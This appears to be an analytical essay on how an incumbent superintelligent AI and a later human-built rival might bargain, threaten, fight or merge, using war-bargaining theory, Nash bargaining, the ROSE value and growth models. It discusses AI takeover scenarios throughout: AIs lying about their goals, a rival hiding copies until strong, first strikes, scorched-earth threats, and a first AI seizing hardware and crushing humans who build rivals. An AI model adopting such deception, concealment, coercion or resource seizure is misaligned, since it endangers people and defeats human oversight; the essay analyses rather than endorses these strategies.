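The programs in these experiments were short and written in a language meant for reading. Today's AIs are neural networks, and even a complete copy of a network's numbers doesn't reveal what it will do in a new situation. Duclaux and colleagues needed about 159,000 lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, to prove their results about a small collection of toy programs. Nobody has produced a comparable proof about the goals of a large neural network.

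A superintelligence might be far better than people at checking whether another AI can be trusted. Even without proofs, it could also test copies of the other AI in millions of simulated situations, including ones where the copy would gain from betrayal. But the AI being tested would have every reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test. The tester would therefore need simulations that another superintelligence couldn't tell from reality, and running so many copies could take a lot of computing power.

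Readable AIs may win out over opaque ones where many AIs compete, because they can make deals with each other. But here there is only one incumbent and one newcomer. The incumbent might have rebuilt itself to be readable, while the newcomer came straight out of human training. The newcomer would need time to make itself readable, and the incumbent would have to leave it alone in the meantime.

Building a successor together doesn't fully solve this either. The rival AIs might be able to verify the successor, since they designed it to be legible. But they would still give it the goals each of them claimed to have, so the thumbtack AI that lied about its first 50 thumbtacks would still get 70.

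### Why proving a secret can destroy it

States also fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would have. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked how this could happen even if leaders were perfectly rational. In his example, two equally strong states can divide $100 or fight over it at a cost of $20 each. Both would do better with an even split, as would two equally strong AIs.

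The two sides can't settle if each is sure it will win. Each then expects $80 from fighting, and $100 can't cover two demands for $80. Fearon argues that rational leaders with the same information should agree on the odds, so a disagreement like this has to come from something one side knows and the other doesn't. The two sides would gain by sharing what they know, but each can gain by exaggerating. If a state could reduce its rival's demands just by saying it was willing to fight, it would say so whether or not it was true, and the rival would learn nothing. By the time Russia warned, in July 1914, that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia, German leaders had already told each other to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

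Showing a rival evidence of one's strength can be worse than being disbelieved. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and had built its plans around their weaknesses. If the Russians had known this, they might have made concessions. But they had no reason to take Japan's word for it, and Fearon points out that explaining how Japan planned to win could have ruined the plan.

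A late rival could be in the same position. Suppose it has found a flaw in the incumbent's defences that gives it a 40 per cent chance of winning a war. If it demands 40 per cent of everything without evidence, the incumbent may think it is bluffing. If it proves its claim by revealing the flaw, the incumbent can fix the flaw, and the rival's chance of winning might fall to 5 per cent.

The incumbent might get around this problem by committing itself first. The two AIs would build a successor to check the rival's secret and give the rival more if it proved real. For this to work, the successor must already control enough that the incumbent can't fix the flaw and take everything back, so the AIs would have to complete much of the merger before they knew its terms. By asking for the check, the rival would also reveal that there is something to look for. And the secret might be a way to cheat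 in the merger, in which case the rival would prefer to keep quiet.

### The temptation to strike first

Even if neither side has any secrets, they may be unable to trust each other's promises. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can credibly promise not to. The prospect of meeting again doesn't deter them, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate.

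In an illustrative version with 100 units at stake, either AI would have a 70 per cent chance of winning if it struck first, and a war would cost each of them 10 units. A surprise attack would then be worth 60 units to either AI, so each would need at least 60 to keep the peace, but there are only 100 to divide. If a war cost each of them 25, an attack would be worth only 45, and an even split would keep the peace. In general, no split is safe if the advantage of striking first instead of second (here 40 percentage points, or 40 units) is greater than the two sides' combined costs of war.

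Fearon doubts that striking first has often been so valuable among states, since the European powers that went to war in 1914 had been at peace for years with the same weapons. Nobody knows whether the same would hold for superintelligences, because a cyberattack might disable an opponent before it could respond. A jointly built successor could enforce peace between the AIs, but they would have no enforcer while they were building it. Shifts in the balance of power create a related problem, because they can give the side that is losing ground a motive to attack early.

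Fearon finds disputes over things that can't be divided, such as a throne, a less convincing cause of war, since the two sides could draw lots or compensate each other. Powell (2006) argues that these disputes are commitment problems too. His argument fits two AIs that draw lots for a single machine, since the loser still has to honor the result.

### Racing to commit first

An AI that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) warns that this could lead to disaster. He is concerned with agents that choose purely by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care, for instance, whether someone created the present situation out of malice. An agent like that tends to give in to a threat it can no longer prevent, so the others want to make their threats before it makes its own. They may then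 commit too early, without thinking through what will happen.

Suppose two AIs have 100 units to divide, and a war would leave each with 10. An AI can stay flexible, or it can irrevocably commit to fighting unless it gets 80. Two flexible AIs split the 100 evenly. A flexible AI that faces a committed one accepts 20, since that is better than 10. If both commit, they fight. The table uses these made-up figures to show the first AI's result in each case.

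| First AI's choice | Second AI is flexible | Second AI has committed to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay flexible | 50 | 20 |
| Commit to 80 | 80 | 10 |

If the first AI thinks the second is equally likely to be flexible or committed, it expects 45 from committing and 35 from staying flexible. Committing is better whenever the second AI is more than 25 per cent likely to be flexible. But if both AIs reason this way and commit, they fight and get 10 each.

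Once the war is over, both AIs can see that an even split would have been better. Each may still have reasoned well, because it chose before it knew what the other would do. Both may even have been right about the odds. If each AI commits three-quarters of the time, and both know this, neither can do better by changing its behaviour. They will fight 56 per cent of the time and get 27.5 each on average. So intelligent agents may go to war even though it is wasteful.

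Program equilibrium doesn't remove this danger, since an AI can commit before looking at the other's program. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and only need a way to secure it. Here the AIs want different settlements, and each gains if the other adapts to its commitment.

An AI could commit to asking for a fair share and turning down anything less. This works if nearly every other AI shares its idea of fairness, or if the others look at its policy before choosing their own. But an AI that expects others to give in may do neither. Yudkowsky has proposed a softer rule: an AI that rejects an offer makes a counteroffer that is worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side. If both keep doing this, they eventually reach a settlement that wastes something but is better than war, and neither gains by opening with a greedy demand. But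 both have to agree to the procedure, and an AI that is confident the other will back down may refuse, because the other would demand more if it no longer feared war.

Researchers disagree about whether superintelligences would solve this problem. The AIs might have to make commitments before they had thought about it for long, and skill at engineering or science doesn't necessarily make an AI good at bargaining.

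The incumbent has a head start in any such race. Years before humans finish building a rival, it could bind itself to offer that rival almost nothing. But this works only if the rival takes the commitment into account when deciding what to accept. If the rival rejects every offer it considers unfair, regardless of commitments made before it existed, the incumbent will have bound itself to fight a war.

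## What share could a late rival demand?

Even if an incumbent and a late rival trusted each other enough to make a deal, they would still have to agree on how much each would get. Neither would accept less than it would get without a deal, which is called its disagreement point, or threat point.

In Alexander's story about the paperclip and thumbtack AIs, each side's share matches its chance of winning a war. Bargaining theory implies a different split, and the difference matters most when one side is very weak.

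The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, looked for a rule that would pick one deal out of all the possible ones. He assumed that both bargainers are rational and equally skilled, and that each knows the other's preferences. He then set conditions that amount to these four:

1. The bargainers never settle on a deal if another one would be better for both.
2. The units in which each side measures its utility make no difference.
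3. If the two sides are in identical positions, they gain equally.
4. If some of the deals they turned down become unavailable, they still choose the same deal.

The only rule that satisfies all four is to choose the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap belongings, and the swap with the highest product gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept his ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, and the product would fall to 56.

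To see why the rule follows, we can choose units so that the deal with the highest product gives each side a gain of 1. No other deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, the bargainers could agree to a lottery with a small chance of that deal and otherwise the original one, and the lottery would have a higher product. The two sides would be in identical positions if every pair of gains adding up to 2 or less were available, so each would gain 1 by the first and third conditions. Removing those extra deals doesn't change this outcome, by the fourth condition.

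### The split between two AIs with linear goals

Nash's 1950 paper doesn't cover war, because it assumes that neither bargainer can affect the other without the other's consent. But the same rule works if we treat war as the disagreement point.

Call everything the two AIs could divide 1. Suppose the incumbent would win a war with probability p, the winner would take whatever was left, and the war would destroy a fraction c of everything. Both AIs have linear goals, so each cares only about the average amount it can expect:

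- In a war, the incumbent expects p(1 − c) and the rival expects (1 − p)(1 − c).
- Together they expect 1 − c, so peace saves them c.
- The product of their gains is highest when the gains are equal, so each gets half of c on top of what it expected from war.

The incumbent therefore gets p(1 − c) + c/2, and the rival gets (1 − p)(1 − c) + c/2. Nobody has estimated p or c for two superintelligences, so any values are illustrative.

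If the incumbent has a 60 per cent chance of winning and a war would destroy a tenth of everything, the rival expects 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 from war. Adding half of the 0.1 that avoiding war saves gives it 0.41. That is close to the 0.40 it would get if shares matched each side's chance of winning.

If the incumbent has a 99 per cent chance of winning, the rival expects only 0.009 from war, but it still gets the extra 0.05. Its share is 0.059, almost six times the 0.01 that the odds alone would give it. About 85 per cent of that share is its half of the savings from avoiding a war, so the incumbent concedes the share mainly because of the damage the rival could do.

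| Incumbent's chance of winning | Rival's share if war destroys nothing | If war destroys a tenth | If war destroys half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.059 | 0.255 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Even a rival that is certain to lose gets half the value of whatever the war would destroy. It doesn't matter whose weapons would do the damage, so an incumbent that could win only by blowing up its own factories would have to give the rival half the value of those factories too.

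The fraction c is a share of everything at stake, not just of the Earth. If the incumbent had already sent probes to other stars, a war that ruined the solar system would destroy almost none of the cosmic endowment. If it hadn't, and the war destroyed both AIs, neither would get any of it. The rival's share could therefore be far smaller or far larger than 0.059, even if everyone agreed on its odds of winning. Whether it would ever have much chance of winning depends on whether a latecomer could catch up.

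The rival also gets less if it is more averse to risk. Suppose it has diminishing returns, with utility equal to the square root of its share, while the incumbent's goal is still linear. A 1 per cent chance of winning a 0.9 share is then worth the same to the rival as a guaranteed share of 0.00009. With the same odds and the same damage, the rival's share under Nash's rule falls from 0.059 to about 0.038.

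Nash's assumption of equal bargaining skill may not hold between an incumbent and a newcomer. In the 99 per cent case with linear goals, both sides prefer peace to war as long as the rival gets between 0.009 and 0.109. Nash's rule gives the rival the midpoint of that range. The rival might get barely more than 0.009 if the incumbent managed to commit itself first, or almost 0.109 if the rival did.

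### Choosing a threat

So far the disagreement point has been fixed, but an AI might be able to choose how it would fight. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash extended his theory to situations where threats matter. Abreu and Pearce (2015) describe his model in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* as a game with two stages. First, each side chooses what it will do if they can't agree. Then they bargain, and the disagreement point is the outcome if both carry out their threats.

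With linear goals and a total of 1, each side's share is one half, plus half the difference between its own payoff and the other side's if both threats were carried out. So each side wants a threat that hurts the other more than it hurts itself.

Suppose a rival with a 1 per cent chance of winning could also use a scorched-earth strategy that would destroy half of everything without changing the odds. Fighting this way would be worse for the rival than an ordinary war, with an expected payoff of 0.005 instead of 0.009. But it would also reduce the incumbent's expected payoff from 0.891 to 0.495, so by threatening it the rival raises its share of the deal from 0.059 to 0.255. If the rival could threaten to destroy everything, both sides would expect nothing from a war and the rival would get half, whatever its chance of winning.

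The incumbent has much less to gain from threats of its own. The rival expects only 0.009 from an ordinary war, so a threat to leave it with nothing would gain the incumbent at most 0.0045, unless the rival considers some outcome worse than nothing. The incumbent would gain more from defence. If it could reduce a war's damage from a tenth of everything to a hundredth, the rival's share would fall from 0.059 to about 0.015.

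All of this assumes that the two sides would carry out their threats. Once bargaining had failed, the rival would do better to fight an ordinary war than to destroy everything, so it would need some way to commit itself to its threat beforehand. Abreu and Pearce find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the two sides deal with each other repeatedly, but two merging AIs would not do so.

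Building weapons also takes resources, even if nobody uses them. Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining Versus Fighting*, points out that arming changes both what each side would get without a deal and which deals are available. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, model two sides dividing some land. Each side first decides how much of its labour to put into guns instead of production. Guns improve its prospects in a fight but leave less to share, and the two sides can't make an enforceable agreement to disarm.

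Anbarci and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the land. One gives both sides an equal gain over what they would get from fighting, so each has a strong reason to arm. Another, called equal sacrifice, has both sides give up the same amount from the most each could hope to get. When the two sides are alike, equal sacrifice results in fewer guns and makes both better off. They conclude that norms against threats can have benefits, even among people who would fight if they had to.

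That benefit depends on diminishing returns, which their model assumes for land. For AIs with linear goals, the two rules give the same result. In the 99 per cent example, the incumbent could get at most 0.991 and the rival at most 0.109. If each gives up 0.05, they get 0.941 and 0.059, the same split as before.

*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* extends this work to sides that can also trade. Nash's rule always leads to some arming. At least one of the other rules can support peace without any weapons if the gains from trade are large, but if the gains are small enough, every rule leads to arming. Two AIs that both mainly wanted energy might have little to gain from trade. But they might be able to verify an agreement not to arm, a possibility the models exclude.

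### Refusing to pay for destruction

An incumbent that concedes more to a rival that can do more harm gives the rival a reason to become more destructive. The pseudonymous writer Diffractor makes this objection in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Under a rule that works like Nash's model of threats, someone who invents a way to do $1,000 of harm can demand $500 for not using it, even if they have no interest in using it.

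Diffractor suggests ignoring any threat that the other side chose only because it expected concessions in return. A fallback is worth taking seriously if it would be the other side's best response once talks have failed. The scorched-earth strategy fails this test, because the rival would do better in an ordinary war. If the incumbent ignores the scorched-earth threat, the rival's share falls from 0.255 back to 0.059.

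The ordinary war passes the test, though, because if the incumbent offers nothing, the rival does better by fighting for an expected 0.009 than by surrendering. So under this policy the rival still gets the extra 0.05 for the damage that an ordinary war would do.

A stricter incumbent could offer only 0.01, the rival's chance of winning, and add nothing for the damage the rival could do. The rival should prefer that to war, though only by 0.001. Alexander's 60-40 split also gives neither side anything extra for the damage it could do.

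But the rival might fight anyway. If the incumbent gives up the 0.059, it keeps 0.941. If it offers 0.01, it keeps 0.99 when the rival accepts but expects only 0.891 when the rival fights. So the strict policy is better for the incumbent only if the rival is at least 51 per cent likely to back down. As with any commitment, whether the rival backs down may depend on whether it looks at the incumbent's policy before choosing its own.

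Besides slightly wasteful counteroffers, Yudkowsky suggests accepting an unfair demand only some of the time. Suppose two people are dividing $100 and get nothing if they disagree. One thinks an even split is fair, but the other demands $60. The first person can accept with a probability slightly below five-sixths. The greedy person then expects slightly less than $50, so they gain nothing by asking for more than half, but the two still usually reach a deal.

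This works much less well against a rival that has almost nothing to lose. Suppose the incumbent thinks 0.01 is a fair share for the rival, and the rival demands 0.059. The rival expects 0.009 even if the incumbent refuses. To keep the rival's average from rising above 0.01, the incumbent could accept only about 2 per cent of the time, and there would be a war the other 98 per cent.

### The ROSE value

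In September 2022, Diffractor proposed a more precise rule called the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". In a simple case, one person, Bob, can act and the other, Alice, can only pay him. Suppose the most Bob can get by acting alone is $41, but another action would be better for the two of them together. Alice pays him just enough that he takes that action and ends up with $41.01. If Bob brings a gun he has no wish to fire, he still gets $41.01.

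When both sides can act, the rule is applied as if one of them moved first. That side commits to an action and gives the other just enough to make it cooperate. The second side can then offer the first slightly more than it would have got that way, in return for the best joint outcome, and keep the rest. Each side's ROSE value is the average of what it gets when it goes first and what it gets when it goes second.

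When the incumbent has a 99 per cent chance of winning, the rival's share depends heavily on the kind of commitment the rival can make. Suppose first that the rival can only fight or not fight. If the incumbent moves first, it keeps everything except the 0.009 it pays the rival to stay at peace. If the rival moves first, its best option is to commit to a war worth 0.009 to it, and the incumbent pays it that much to call off the war. The rival gets 0.009 either way, and a scorched-earth weapon would not increase that amount.

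Now suppose the rival can commit to fighting unless the incumbent accepts its demand. If the rival moves first, it can demand a share of 0.109, which leaves the incumbent with the 0.891 it would expect from war. If the incumbent moves first, the rival still gets 0.009. The rival's average share is 0.059, the same as under Nash's rule. If the rival can commit in the same way to using its scorched-earth weapon, it can demand 0.505 when it moves first, and its average rises to 0.257.

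So the ROSE value protects the incumbent from a rival that merely has a terrible weapon, but not from one that can credibly threaten to use it unless the incumbent gives it more. Diffractor acknowledged this weakness, and so named the property "threat resistance" instead of "threat immunity". If both sides had very effective conditional threats, each would get about what it could expect from a winner-take-all coin toss. A commenter later reported a new rule that provably handles conditional threats, but said it still needed a lot of work.

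The ROSE value may also be too harsh on the side with few alternatives. Another commenter gave the example of a baker who has already baked a loaf and can only sell it to Alice or throw it away. Under the ROSE value, Alice pays him a cent, which doesn't cover the flour. The baker can avoid this by agreeing on a price before he bakes, but a late rival can't negotiate before it exists.

### What counts as a threat?

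Any policy of refusing threats needs a way to recognise them. You should swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards your car, because your willingness to swerve didn't set it rolling. But if another driver aims at you because they expect you to swerve, you may want to be known as someone who doesn't. A rival AI could make these cases hard to tell apart by rewriting itself so that it would attack no matter what the incumbent did. Like the boulder, it would then not respond to the incumbent's choices, and the incumbent would have to work out whether the rival had rewritten itself to win concessions.

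A rival could also change what it wants. Diffractor's test ignores threats that the other side wouldn't really want to carry out, so a rival could make its threats count by making itself really want destruction. A commenter on Diffractor's earlier post raised a version of this problem, that bargainers may have a reason to change their preferences before they bargain.

Even honest AIs might disagree about who is threatening whom. Suppose a homeowner would shoot at anyone who tried to steal their gold. This makes stealing worse for the thief, so it is formally a conditional threat, but hardly anyone thinks the thief should ignore it and rob the house. We call it defence because we think the gold belongs to the homeowner.

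The incumbent would presumably regard any demand as extortion, because it would have kept everything if the rival had never existed. The rival might reply that nobody owns distant galaxies that neither of them has reached, and that the incumbent is threatening to kill it for taking a fair share. Bargaining theory doesn't settle this, because each side has a different idea of what would have happened without the threat.

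One suggestion is to use what would actually happen if talks failed as the baseline. Neither side could then complain that it would have done better by walking out. But if talks always succeed, nobody learns what would have happened, and two superintelligences might have only one chance to find out.

### How the rival's claim grows

The rival's share also depends on when the two AIs bargain. Before the rival exists, it has no chance of winning a war and can't destroy anything, so its share under the formula is zero. Its share grows as it builds factories, spreads copies of itself and develops weapons. The figures below are invented to illustrate how quickly that share could grow.

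| Stage | Incumbent's chance of winning | Fraction a war would destroy | Rival's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans haven't built it | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| It has just started running | 99.99% | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| It has hidden copies and a few factories | 99% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| It has spread widely | 90% | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| It is as strong as the incumbent | 50% | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The incumbent would want to settle as early as possible, while the rival would want to drag out the talks. But the incumbent can attack instead of waiting. If it attacks when the rival has just started running, it expects to keep about 0.9989 of everything, compared with 0.86 if it waits until the rival has spread widely and then makes a deal.

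To avoid an early attack, the rival would have to permanently accept a share of no more than about 0.0011. It might do so gladly, since it expects only about 0.0001 from an immediate war. But the incumbent would have little reason to trust a promise to keep to that share if the rival will soon be strong enough to demand 0.14. Fearon and Powell describe this commitment problem between states when one is gaining power. The AIs could solve it by merging at once, or by giving the incumbent some way to stop the rival from growing. Either would require the incumbent to trust a rival it had barely had time to inspect.

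A late rival's future strength would increase the share it could demand only if the incumbent would let it grow after talks failed. If the incumbent would attack at once, the disagreement point (the outcome without a deal) is a war against the rival at its current strength.

A rival would therefore have good reason to hide until it was stronger, and the humans who built it might help it hide. In the example, if the rival already had hidden copies and a few factories when the incumbent first noticed it, the incumbent would have to offer it about 33 times as much as on the day the rival started running.

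## Could a rival built later ever catch up?

In the invented figures above, the rival eventually became as strong as the incumbent. Catching up would be easy if the incumbent stopped growing. But the incumbent would presumably keep building factories and improving itself while the rival did the same, so the rival would have to grow faster to catch up.

### A head start as a ratio

Suppose the incumbent's resources double every four months. The rival starts a year later, at the same size the incumbent started, and grows just as fast. By then the incumbent has doubled three times, so it is 8 times the rival's size. Four months later both have doubled, and the incumbent is still 8 times as large. With a three-year head start, the incumbent doubles nine times and is 512 times as large. In general, the ratio is 2^(L/D), where L is the head start and D is the doubling time.

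The rival never closes this gap, but its delay stays constant. With a three-year delay, it reaches any given size three years after the incumbent did. The table shows how much larger the incumbent is in several cases.

| Doubling time | One-year head start | Three-year head start |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.02 times | 1.07 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 8 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 512 times |
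| 1 month | 4,096 times | about 69 billion times |

The four months is only illustrative, because nobody has measured how fast a superintelligence could double its resources. Thirty years is roughly how long countries have taken to double their output in recent history, according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The essay estimates that after AGI, which here means AI that can do people's mental and physical work, machines and factories might double about once a year, and that they could double in weeks at the limit of technology.

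To catch up, the rival has to double faster than the incumbent. If the incumbent doubled every four months and the rival every three, the rival would gain one doubling a year and need nine years to close a 512-fold gap. In those nine years the incumbent would grow about 134 million times larger, unless it ran out of room to grow.

Forethought describes how a single company might overtake the rest of the world. The company starts with $1 trillion of machines and factories and doubles them every month for nine months, reaching $512 trillion, compared with about $400 trillion for everyone else. Forethought at first thought growth that fast was unlikely so soon after AGI, but later called it more plausible. But the company succeeds only because the rest of the world hardly grows in those nine months. If everyone else also doubled every month, the company would still have one four-hundredth as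 much as they did.

### Growth that speeds up

Forethought thinks growth would accelerate after AGI, because an economy could turn its output into more AI workers, who would produce still more output. It acknowledges that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration. Its illustration uses this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant. The economy's growth rate is k times its current size, so a bigger economy grows faster.

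Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the incumbent starts at size 2, the rival starts at size 1, and k is 0.1 a year. At first the incumbent grows at 20 per cent a year and the rival at 10 per cent. The incumbent is 2.7 times as large as the rival after two years, 6 times as large after four years, and 51 times as large after 4.9 years. The rival is five years behind the whole time, but the incumbent gets much more done in each successive year. The equation makes the incumbent infinitely large after five years, so in reality growth would have to slow down before then.

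Trade can stop a leading country from pulling away, because two countries that trade heavily grow more like one economy. A country with a quarter of world output couldn't refuse to trade and still outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries traded with each other. But a side that has more than half of everything could. An incumbent that had already taken over would presumably have far more than half.

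### When technology reaches its limits

A lead in technology lasts only while there are useful things left to discover. Forethought expects that a leading country would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and that others would then catch up. But the leader could use its temporary lead to take resources, which it would still have after the others caught up.

Suppose a side's power is its level of technology multiplied by its resources. If the incumbent has technology of 100 and resources of 1,000, and the rival has 1 of each, the incumbent is 100,000 times as powerful. If both later reach a technological ceiling of 200, the incumbent is only 1,000 times as powerful, because the rival has matched its technology but still has a thousandth of its resources.

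Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so the rest is an obvious resource to take. An AI that started with about as much energy as the Earth receives and doubled its use every four months would need roughly ten years to use the sun's whole output. A rival that started ten years later would find none left.

A rival that started three years later would find almost all of the sun's energy unclaimed, because the incumbent would be using about half a millionth of it. If both then kept doubling their energy use peacefully at the same rate until all of it was claimed, the rival would end up with about 0.2 per cent of the total and the incumbent with 512 times as much. If the rival started one year later instead, it would end up with 11 per cent.

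Those shares assume that the incumbent takes energy only in proportion to its size. Forethought leaves open whether a leader could take more, perhaps by arriving first and keeping others out. It also suggests that whoever controlled the solar system could plausibly then control everything beyond it. A late start matters a lot there because the speed of light limits both sides. If their space probes travel equally fast, the side that launches three years later arrives three years later, and the other side may already have claimed the galaxy.

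### Followers who copy

The rival could copy existing discoveries instead of making them all itself. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States during parts of the twentieth century because they could adopt technology that already existed. Forethought considers copying the best objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest. AI companies copy each other too. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods.

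Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how far behind some of these followers are. They compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the open-weight model with the highest score on an index that combines many tests. Then they found the most recent date when the world's best model was not significantly better than that one.

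The average lag was four months. It would be six months if the open-weight model had to score higher than the model it was catching up with, instead of merely coming close enough that the difference could be chance. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. So the followers have kept pace with the leaders without overtaking them, much as in the arithmetic for equal growth rates. (The measured lag and the illustrative doubling time are both four months only by coincidence.)

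The real gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and the leading companies don't always release their best models. The lag also varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly.

This is evidence about followers who can copy a leader that does little to stop them. Leading companies sell access to their models, and a competitor can train its own model on the output. Even an announcement can help a competitor. Forethought thinks OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce by publishing a graph of how the model's performance improved with more computing power. An incumbent AI wouldn't need customers and would have no reason to publish anything.

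The companies in Epoch AI's comparison also all employ human researchers and can buy computer chips. People trying to build a late rival might have very few chips, and the incumbent might do research far faster than they could. If it worked 100 times as fast, it would make as much progress in four months as they would in 33 years. Test scores also don't measure how many factories or power stations a model's owner has, so a late rival could match the incumbent on every test and still have a tiny fraction of its resources.

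An incumbent AI could probably keep secrets more easily than a government could, because it would not have to stop competing companies from making profitable sales abroad. But Forethought thinks it is unrealistic to prevent another country from getting hold of machines and taking them apart. If people lived near the incumbent's robots, they might capture one and give it to the rival to study.

### Decisive strategic advantage

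In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other areas large enough to let its holder "achieve complete world domination". A leader could gain one through military superiority or, as Forethought points out, by outgrowing everyone else without attacking anyone.

Bostrom thought that an AI might gain such a lead by improving itself. At first, humans would do most of the work of improving it. After a crossover point, the AI would do most of it, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, Bostrom thought the AI's intelligence would then probably rise fast or moderately fast, though he didn't rule out a slow rise. The post calls this one of the book's most controversial arguments, and its writer doesn't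 think it holds.

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued from historical cases that a project could gain this kind of lead even if AI improved gradually. A few months later, Kokotajlo decided he had made an important mistake by confusing a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. If everyone is making discoveries ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret discoveries to stay three years ahead. That is hard for a project that gets most of its ideas from public research, but an incumbent that did all its own research and shared none of it wouldn't have this problem.

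It is also unclear how large a lead must be to be decisive. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world if it had dropped its first few atomic bombs on Soviet cities and quickly made more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing most of its manufacturing and much of its army and territory in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities wouldn't have crippled it.

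In that discussion, Christiano considered a project with a budget of $1 billion. Even if it became 10,000 times as productive, he said, it would have only a modest fraction of the world's output, and at 1,000 times it would be smaller than the world's militaries. A late rival might start out about as small. If it doubled every four months, it would need nearly four and a half years to grow 10,000-fold, and the incumbent could grow by the same factor in that time.

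An advantage that is decisive against humans may not be decisive against another superintelligence. An AI might take over by persuading or hacking people while owning little more than the computers it runs on. A newer model could then be a match for it within days. But the first AI could use its power over humans to make sure any rival started with very little.

One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks a competitor would stop being a serious threat once the first AI had seized all the available computing hardware, and that the faster the first AI improved, the less a later one could accomplish without that hardware. Another commenter thinks a second AI is highly probable and expects the first to crush any humans who try to build it. The two disagree about how dangerous the humans would be, but in both accounts the first AI acts before the rival can grow.

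### Is there a ceiling on intelligence?

Another commenter on the post doubted that an incumbent would need to worry about human-built rivals. A superintelligence would be much better than humans at building the next generation of superintelligences, the commenter argued, so its own successors would be far ahead of anything humans could make. It should worry more about whether those successors would share its goals.

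Someone replied that this doesn't make human-built rivals harmless, because an AI can have more than one problem at a time. The first commenter accepted that such rivals could matter, but only if a modified version of the "low ceiling conjecture" were true. The usual version says that intelligence can't go much beyond the human level, or can do so only very slowly. The modified version puts the ceiling slightly higher, so an AI could quickly become superintelligent but couldn't then improve much further. An AI that humans built later might reach the same ceiling and become a relevant rival.

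The commenter is probably right that a latecomer could become as intelligent as the incumbent only if intelligence had a low ceiling or the latecomer had a faster way to improve. But the incumbent would still have more resources, as it would if technology had a ceiling.

The rival could also catch up if the incumbent doesn't know how to pass on its goals to its successors. The incumbent might then be afraid to improve itself, while humans who didn't share that fear kept building better models, and the rival could become more intelligent than the incumbent. In the earlier example with a doubling time of four months, an incumbent that stopped growing altogether for three years would lose its entire 512-fold lead. But it would probably keep building factories during that time, so it might still have more resources than a more intelligent rival.

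### Doing damage without catching up

A rival that never catches up could still do serious damage, and that threat alone could be enough to get it a share in a deal. How much damage it could do depends on the size of each side and on how easy it is to attack compared with defending.

Suppose the incumbent has 512 units of resources and the rival has 1 unit, which it puts entirely into an attack. If defending against an attack takes 10 times as many resources as making it, the incumbent has to use 10 units, or about 2 per cent of what it has. If defence takes 100 times as many, the incumbent has to use about a fifth. If it takes 1,000 times as many, the incumbent can't fully protect itself. An incumbent with only a one-year lead would have 8 units, so it couldn't protect itself even if defence took only 10 times as many resources as attack.

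These ratios are invented, and nobody knows what the real ones would be for superintelligences. If both sides keep growing at the same rate and the cost ratio stays the same, the incumbent must keep devoting the same fraction of its resources to defence. If growth accelerates, that fraction shrinks.

Growing larger can also give the incumbent more to defend. If it has 512 sites and the rival can attack any of them, stationing 1 unit of defence at each would use up everything it has. It might do better to accept the occasional loss, since each site holds only a 512th of its resources. Accepting losses wouldn't work against a weapon that could spread from one site to all the others, such as a program that exploited a flaw in software they all used.

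Christiano guesses that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to defend itself against humans and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of humanity seriously inconveniencing it. For comparison, he puts a trillionth of humanity's own resources at about $100 a year. But his guess covers only humans, not a superintelligence they might build.

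The rival could also steal from the incumbent. In the discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant suggested that a project could come to dominate the world economy if it stole wealth faster than the economy grew. Theft makes the rival larger and the incumbent smaller, so it can close a gap much faster than growth alone. Suppose the incumbent has 512 units of resources, the rival has 1, and both double every four months. The rival is then three years behind. If it steals a tenth of the incumbent's resources, the incumbent has about 461 units and the rival about 52, which puts the rival just over one year behind. Stealing only a hundredth would leave it a little over two years behind.

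Robots and automated factories might be particularly easy to steal, because whoever controls their software controls them. But Christiano objected that theft works as a strategy only for someone who is better at it than everyone else. He thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its property confiscated than to get away with stealing the world's resources. A late rival would have to steal from an opponent that had more experience and far more computing power, and that could just as easily steal from it.

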